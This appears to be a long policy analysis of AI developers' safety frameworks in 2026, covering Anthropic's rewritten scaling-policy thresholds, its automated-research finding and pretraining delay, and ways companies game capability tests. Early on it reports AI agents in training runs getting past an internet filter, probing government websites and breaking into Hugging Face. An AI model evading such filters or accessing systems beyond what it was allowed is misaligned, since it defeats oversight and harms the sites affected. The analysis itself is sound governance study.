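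A later pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Late that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

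OpenAI thus imposed its broadest restrictions of the year in response to its agents' actions, although its written thresholds described their capabilities. This is one reason to write incidents into a policy. OpenAI acted without such a rule, but it had to decide during each crisis how much to stop and for how long.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's trigger in November 2026 involved no comparable accident. The company had to decide how fast its own work was going and why.

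Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The rate has to be double both what the company would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
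- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This kind of progress multiplies, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In general, if the usual yearly gain is g and progress runs at r times its usual rate, the new yearly gain is g^r.

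Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better systems, which then speed up the work further. Making researchers twice as productive would not meet the threshold, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the pace of results. Steady progress would not meet it either, even if Anthropic thought progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

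Several of these conditions require judgement. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The wording "observe or expect" means a forecast can meet the threshold before any measurement does. The rate of progress has to double, but AI only has to be "plausibly" the cause.

### How the threshold came to be met

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the 2 November version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition (Pearl, *Anthropic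 Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*, 2026).

METR published its own findings on 5 November. Its investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and algorithms, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate had been 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the new rate would be about 65-fold a year, with a range from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

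The definition requires a factor of two, which is just above the estimate and well inside the interval, so the threshold would count as met under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping significantly by then, progress without AI was slower than this baseline, and the true ratio is higher than the estimate.

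The evidence that AI had contributed to the acceleration was less borderline. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that AI probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the estimated share at about 80 percent. The definition requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and this estimate easily meets that requirement.

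Staff surveys gave similar evidence but are harder to use. People working with the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while overall progress had roughly doubled. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have finished their own tasks 12 times as fast but still had to wait for experiments, computers and decisions. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

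Outsiders could not have reached these conclusions from public data. Mowshowitz notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

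Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon report on where it stood against its policy.

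Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it. But METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Crossing a threshold can be an early warning even when catastrophe isn't close, and a company that assumes otherwise will be reluctant to announce that it has crossed one.

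Anthropic revised its prospectus on 10 November. Pearl reports that the company now said it had breached the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian summary of his article, says more cautiously that Anthropic indicated the threshold should be considered met. It adds that the company expected the pace to rise considerably with its next generations of models. Anthropic may therefore have relied on the word "expect" in its definition, which lets it treat the threshold as met without claiming that it has measured a full doubling or that AI can build its own successor alone.

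Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models changed much in the eight days between the two versions. METR's report came out in that time, but Anthropic had received the text beforehand so that it could request cuts. Anthropic may have finished its own analysis. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons not to understate a risk in what it tells investors, an incentive that most safety policies don't provide. Both versions describe much the same situation, but whether the duties applied depended on the choice between "imminently" and "already".

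### What the finding required

The clearest new duty was an outside review. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must submit any heavily redacted risk report on that model to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer sees an almost complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Trust can request a review earlier, and Anthropic had invited METR in before making the finding. But because the duty depends on the company's own finding, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do so by interpreting the definition narrowly.

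At this level, Anthropic also plans to fund ambitious research on protecting its models against the best-resourced attackers. It plans to keep central logs of all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. It will also examine Claude's behaviour systematically and try to make its internal testers better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. A company would have to begin most of this work long before the threshold, and the work can continue while the next model trains.

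Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level four on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. The developer would also have to guard against its own insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It has committed to a delay only in certain cases that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a significant lead.

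In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expected it to influence Anthropic but saw little in it that would bind the company, which could change it at any time. The text of version 3.4 largely supports him on the question of halting work. When the threshold was met, the duties that followed concerned security, monitoring and disclosure, and probably none of them required Anthropic to stop.

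### The pretraining delay

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause in releases would last until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

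Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". This leaves open whether the threshold finding of 10 November influenced the decision, as the timing suggests it may have. The finding probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company would have had trouble arguing that it had the kind of lead that makes a delay compulsory. The policy also says that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and the delay is best understood as a choice of that kind.

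The delay was a large sacrifice by industry standards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and Google had released four frontier models since the middle of October. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't measure how serious the issues were. But if many of them could have exposed a model's weights, the company had good reason to fix them before training a more valuable model.

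The delay also counts against the most pessimistic prediction about Anthropic. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow its work unilaterally, and that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI. Anthropic then did slow down unilaterally, at least briefly. Mowshowitz's broader complaint still holds, because Anthropic remains free to decide whether to delay next time. Investors who now own shares in the company may also have views on that decision.

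Another measure addressed the research threshold more directly. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work, so that people can study the model before it is used to build its successor. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and all work on the next one has to wait for it. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and cut the number of generations from about six a year to about five. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would cut it to two or three. The shorter wait will probably have a smaller effect than in this example, since researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

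Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. That leaves the company to judge its own progress when further delay would hurt it most. A dated list of the work required before pretraining would let METR or the company's own staff check in January whether Anthropic was ready or just unwilling to wait longer.

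## How the criteria have been rewritten

A company that writes its own triggers can also rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It gave reasons for the changes, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. But a company trying to avoid a restriction would give reasons too, so it matters who can change a trigger and when.

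Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to log the differences between versions and to publish each new one "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may get no advance notice. The two people who propose changes also decide whether a model may go ahead, so they can propose changing a rule that would block it. The Trust can advise against a change but cannot block it. Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, so the Trust has more say over who checks the company's reasoning than over the rules.

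The clause makes no exception for models already in testing. Suppose Anthropic starts evaluating a model on Monday, finds by Wednesday that it is close to a threshold, and publishes a higher threshold on Friday. The clause would not require the company to judge the model by Monday's version. A simple fix would be to hold any model already in training to the stricter of the old and new versions. If the old criterion was a mistake, the company would have to apply it to one more model, but nobody could accuse it of changing the rule to let that model through.

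Outsiders also have to be able to see what changed. Anthropic publishes a *redline*, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion, for some versions. Its list of versions up to May 2026 includes redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or 3.0, each of which dropped a major promise. A redline for 3.0 would have been of little use because the company had rewritten the whole document.

### From the first policy to Claude Opus 4

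In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It also promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-4, before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. The second promise was meant to ensure that the criteria were written before the models they would apply to, when the company would not yet know which definition would be inconvenient.

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but changed how Anthropic would determine whether a pause was due. The company dropped tests specified in advance with the board's approval and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

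Version 2.0 also downgraded one trigger and added another. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help needed ASL-3 safeguards, but the new version required only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had described called for those safeguards. The new trigger covered models that could significantly advance AI development.

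Anthropic also disclosed where it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year. It finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, its testers did not design the evaluations to establish the sixfold safety buffer. They also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better, without amending the policy.

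Few companies publish a list of their lapses, and Anthropic judged that none of its own had made its models meaningfully less safe. But it concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and the new version relaxed several of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the deadline from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. Elicitation was the only area where the company mainly changed its practice, by tracking the gaps systematically. If a company handles most of its lapses by changing the rule, outsiders will learn little from its compliance record, even if that record is excellent.

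In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. According to the changelog, dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so keeping the promise would have added needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This protects much less, because by then the company knows what its newest model can do. Less than two months after version 2.1, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The summary of version 2.1 on the company's updates page calls the changes minor and does not mention the dropped promise.

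Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the list of people ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees controlled by a capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all other sophisticated insiders.

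Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a *universal jailbreak* (a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic cited no new evidence in its explanation and could have made the same argument in 2024, when it last revised the standard.

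### Version 3.0

In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter standards are in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need at each level, because the company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It now calls for a strong argument that the model is safe.

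The rewrite also removed the threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Reaching it had required a detailed case about misalignment, and Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The new policy came two weeks after the company reported that difficulty. It had no equivalent threshold and noted only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier ones.

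The timing is awkward, but for the risk of sabotage by misaligned models, Version 3.0 replaced a conditional duty with a regular one. Anthropic must report on its models' risks, including this one, every three to six months, whether or not any model crosses a threshold. This duty is harder to avoid by interpreting a definition narrowly.

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as firm commitments. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it cannot reach them. The policy makes no similar promise about its thresholds, although the temptation to relax them is greater.

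One goal shows how an advance criterion can work well. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined results of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The original wording is still on the page. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and failure would not have obliged it to delay anything.

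### Two thresholds rewritten in 2026

Four more versions had come out by July. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its new powers over outside review, and the others changed two thresholds, among other things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each change.

| Threshold | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or it will "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation |
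| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can "significantly help threat actors" cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19 | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for weapons whose effects are "comparable to or worse than" those of Covid-19 |

The February wording on research could have meant either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI itself improved twice as fast. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic chose the second, more demanding meaning in version 3.1. The company says on its updates page that the change did not significantly affect the substance of the policy, although it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the changelog.

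By July, the baseline had also changed, from the average pace of progress between 2018 and 2024 to at least the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI. If capabilities grew 6-fold a year on average but 9-fold a year in the fastest period, doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two years' growth into one, which is 36-fold annual growth under the old baseline and 81-fold under the new one.

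The July revision also excluded steady progress from the criteria, even where progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was slowing progress might keep offsetting the help from AI. That may be true, but only while the cause of the slowdown persists. If a chip shortage were the cause, for instance, a new supply could make progress accelerate with little warning.

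But the July wording also counts expected progress. Anthropic relied on this in November, when it found that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Although parts of the rewrite made the threshold harder to meet, Anthropic still met the revised version within about four months.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its weapons threshold, making it harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce experts instead of just helping an attacker, but the weapon can be less destructive. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), presents the rewrite as a loosening, but it mentions only the first change. A model that greatly helps a team of experts build something far worse than Covid-19, but could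 not replace any of them, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that could replace a leading specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as Covid-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

The change probably loosened the rule for the next few models, since a model can usually help experts before it can replace them. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better matches the danger it is worried about. The changelog does not list the test results the company had seen by then, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a particular model would have crossed the old threshold.

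The new definition is at least easier to apply. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates that would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if the best AI models still dated from 2023. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz observes that both thresholds have gone from simple statements to more specific ones. This leaves less room to disagree about what a definition means, though people can still disagree about whether a model meets it.

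### Competitor clauses

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. In two of them it promises to delay its work if necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research-automation threshold.

If Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because delay reduces the lead, this clause could not require a company six months ahead to delay for much more than six months, however dangerous its model was.

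Alternatively, there may be strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then delay until its overall precautions match or exceed theirs, as far as it can judge. This duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make such a case. If there were four of them, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to, the chance that all four could would be about 41 percent. Even then, the duty would apply only if there were strong evidence about each of them.

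In the remaining case, one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for a similar effort or cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

None of this requires a delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Under the appendix, the duty to delay begins only when the evidence is clear or strong, so doubt about competitors removes it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, by contrast, doubt about the model was enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, which the company says was already true.

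OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has the opposite default. Its requirements stand unless a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without adequate safeguards, in which case OpenAI may lower them. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

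When nobody is sure what rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause keeps the restriction in place and Anthropic's does not, so OpenAI's is the stronger commitment, at least on paper. But if several companies had OpenAI's clause, each could keep lowering its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met.

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its 2025 rules. Google DeepMind's main revision of 2025, in September, mostly added to its rules. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A new threshold has little effect on a company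 until a model comes close to it, but reviewing internal use can slow down the company's researchers.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that safety depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. A lone pause makes the world less safe if losing that influence adds more danger than pausing the company's own model removes.

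The argument is logically sound, but a company has to estimate both quantities itself. It is likely to think its own models are safer than other developers' models and to overestimate how much good its influence does. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

The argument also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Its new policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept the pause as its default and suspended it only once rivals were shown to be moving ahead without safeguards, an approach similar to OpenAI's clause. Anthropic could reply that it might never get convincing evidence about its rivals in time, and would then have to continue a harmful pause. So the disagreement is partly about whether wrongly pausing or wrongly continuing is worse when nobody knows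 what the rivals are doing.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, thought that committing to specific requirements in advance had been a mistake and that some of those requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He preferred ambitious goals backed by public reports. He did not claim that current models had become a catastrophic danger, or that the company had only just realised that regulation would be slow.

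The record partly supports him. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's own review, the old policy led to modestly stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but it did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A firm duty to stop is hard to apply when people cannot agree whether its condition has been met. But the safeguards that Anthropic counts among the policy's successes came from a firm requirement tied to a threshold, so looser goals would not necessarily have worked better.

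Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop, or who argued that regulation could wait, cannot easily undo that choice. He credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the commitment in practice. But he thinks people will now find it harder to trust Anthropic, and developers and governments will find it harder to trust one another.

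Anthropic's policy always had a revision clause, and even the 2023 version allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency. These provisions weaken the charge that the company broke a promise, but they don't remove it. Readers could expect a revision clause to allow changes to details, but few would have taken it to mean that the company could drop the central commitment before any emergency had arrived.

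In their review for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, Williams and Freund list the old policy's incentive against declaring a threshold reached as a second justification, separate from the collective problem of careless rivals. A company can address the collective problem by making its duty to pause depend on what rivals do. It can address the incentive by having someone else judge whether a threshold has been reached. Version 3.0 mostly reduced the consequences of reaching a threshold and still left that judgement to the company.

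The argument continued in the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. He included version 3.0 because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei answered by listing costly choices Anthropic had made, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to the release of its Mythos model. In November he added the six-week pretraining delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

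These choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They do not replace the promise, because nobody outside the company could have known about the delay in advance and planned around it. Amodei now writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This has the form of an if-then commitment but is closer to a general assurance, because it depends entirely on what the company believes, and he does not say there what evidence would change that belief.

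### Learning or moving the goalposts

Criteria written in 2023 were bound to contain mistakes, so a policy that never changed would also be a bad sign. Four tests help distinguish a company that revises its criteria because it has learned something from one that loosens them to allow its next model.

The most important question about a change to the criteria is whether the company made it before knowing the result. The researchers in the laboratory trial with novices could lower a cut-off fairly because they did not know who had used AI. AI developers are rarely in that position, since their staff use a new model for weeks before anyone writes a formal assessment. Outsiders can check how close the company's models were to the threshold when the company changed it.

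It also helps to ask whether new evidence, such as an incident or a failed test, justified the change. If the company relies on an argument that was available when it wrote the rule, it should explain why the argument persuaded it only now.

Another test is whether the company ever tightens its rules. If the first thresholds were honest guesses, some should have turned out too strict and others too loose. If each of eight revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen the policy, the chance that all eight would loosen it is 1 in 256. This is only a rough guide, because a company that deliberately started out cautious should expect to loosen its rules more often than it tightens them.

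Anthropic passes this test overall. It has tightened its rules on reporting and outside review, and has added thresholds for abilities that its models did not yet have. Most of the loosening, by contrast, affected duties to test, secure models or stop, which were already in force or soon would be. Anthropic did not always tighten disclosure either. Version 3.4 requires the company to announce when it has redacted a public risk report, but lets it show the complete report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see it.

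The last test is whether an outsider approved the change. None of the revisions needed an outsider's consent, since the policy requires only that the board consult the Trust. Here is how three of them do on all four tests:

| Test | Exclusion of insiders, May 2025 | End of the unilateral pause, February 2026 | Research threshold, February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made before the result was known? | No, in effect | Partly | Doubtful |
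| Justified by new evidence? | None given | Partly | Partly |
| Tightened anything? | No | Yes, on reporting | Yes, by counting forecasts |
| Needed an outsider's approval? | No | No | No |

The exclusion of insiders does worst on the tests, which measure how much outsiders should trust a change they cannot check for themselves. Anthropic narrowed the security standard after deciding that its next leading model would have ASL-3 safeguards, so it knew the standard was about to apply. It may still have been right about the danger from insiders, since a company can make a correct change in a way that gives people good reason to suspect it.

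Anthropic's decision to end the unilateral pause is harder to judge. No competitor had yet forced the decision. Two years of ambiguous test results were evidence that the old criteria worked badly, but they showed that the thresholds were hard to measure, not that a lone pause would be harmful. The argument against pausing alone was already available in 2023, when METR suggested an exception for the case where careless rivals race ahead. Anthropic was also finding it harder to show that its latest model was below a research threshold, so it made the decision when it may have been close to that threshold.

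The timing of the change to the research threshold is also suspicious. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did have a good reason to clarify the definition, since readers had found a real ambiguity in it. The best evidence in the company's favour is that it announced a finding in November, which it would hardly have done if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid one.

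By then, the finding also committed Anthropic to much less. Version 2.2 had its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy without the required safeguards once it was met. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could declare that it had met the threshold and probably carry on. If strict obligations had been discouraging honest findings, as the second justification for version 3.0 holds, then the rewrite worked as intended, making the company more willing to declare a threshold met by requiring less of it afterwards.

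## Ways of meeting the wording and missing the purpose

A company can also escape a restriction without changing the rule's wording. It can game the rule by choosing a test on which its model does badly, or by deciding that the rule does not cover this kind of model. If the company instead revises the rule, for example by raising a threshold that its model is about to cross, anyone can see the change by comparing the two versions. To detect gaming, outsiders would have to know how the company tested the model and how it interpreted the rule.

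A company can game a trigger without meaning to. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky's remark that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. But a team choosing between two defensible tests may drift towards the one that would not lead to a pause, without anyone deciding to cheat. None of the critics cited below has produced an internal document showing that a company meant to evade its rule, so intent can only be inferred.

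### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. For example, an exam becomes a worse measure of what pupils know when their teachers start teaching to it.

Companies usually want their models to score highly, but on a test for dangerous abilities they benefit from a low score. They can get one by making the model less dangerous or, with less effort, by finding test conditions in which it does badly. A model just below the threshold escapes the restriction entirely, so a difference of a few points matters most near the threshold.

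xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a rule with a number in it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, describes what happened. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent.

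xAI may have made that later model more honest in general, or only more honest on questions like the ones in MASK. The score cannot distinguish between the two. One result just under a limit proves little, because some models will land there by chance, though a long run of them would be hard to explain that way. A better check is to try the model on an honesty test that xAI had no reason to aim at. If the improvement is real, most of it should carry over.

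### Choosing among tests

A company can also run several different tests and report only the most favorable result. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, the same as for repeating one test five times. But selective reporting is harder to spot when the tests are different, because running five different tests looks thorough.

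The value of a clean result depends on how the company came to report it. Take the earlier example, in which 10 percent of models are dangerous and a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones:

| What the company reports | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No result | 10% |
| A clean result on a test it named in advance | 2.7% |
| A clean result it picked from five after seeing them all | 7% |
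| Clean results on all five | about 0.01% |

If all five tests share a weakness, the company gains little by picking among them, but five clean results are then hardly better evidence than one.

A written rule can have the same problem even if nobody picks a favourite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released that February, explains that a model had to excel on all three of the company's cyber tests before OpenAI would consider it High. The company had found that severe past attacks each required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. But under this rule, a dangerous model is cleared if any one test fails to detect its skill. If each test independently had a 20 percent chance of failing this way, the rule would clear about 49 percent of dangerous models. GPT-5.2-Codex had matched the new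 model on one test and scored 87 percent on another, compared with the new model's 90, yet OpenAI had kept it below High for lack of consistency.

A cut-off score also means little unless the company commits to a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI had added four scenarios to its Cyber Range, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, for a total of 15. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of them, or 80 percent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from three months earlier, solved nine, or 60 percent. All nine were among the 11 older scenarios, so it would have scored 82 percent on the old set. It would therefore have reached a 75 percent cut-off on the old set but not on the new one. There is no sign that OpenAI added scenarios to keep scores down, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High anyway.

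The obvious remedy is to name the test set in advance and disclose every test run, including unfinished ones. OpenAI disclosed that technical problems had kept it from running six of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. A reader can work out that a score of 90 percent on the other 34 means between 77 and 92 percent on the full set. Fixed sets go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's frequent additions show, so a company would need to score at least one model on both the old and the new set whenever it changes the set. The evidence that disclosure works comes mainly from medicine, where trial registration let outsiders catch researchers switching outcomes but often didn't lead to corrections.

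### Weak elicitation

A model will also score low if its testers make little effort to elicit its abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company's tests are meant to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It acknowledges that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. It does not specify how many hours, attempts or dollars the testing should involve.

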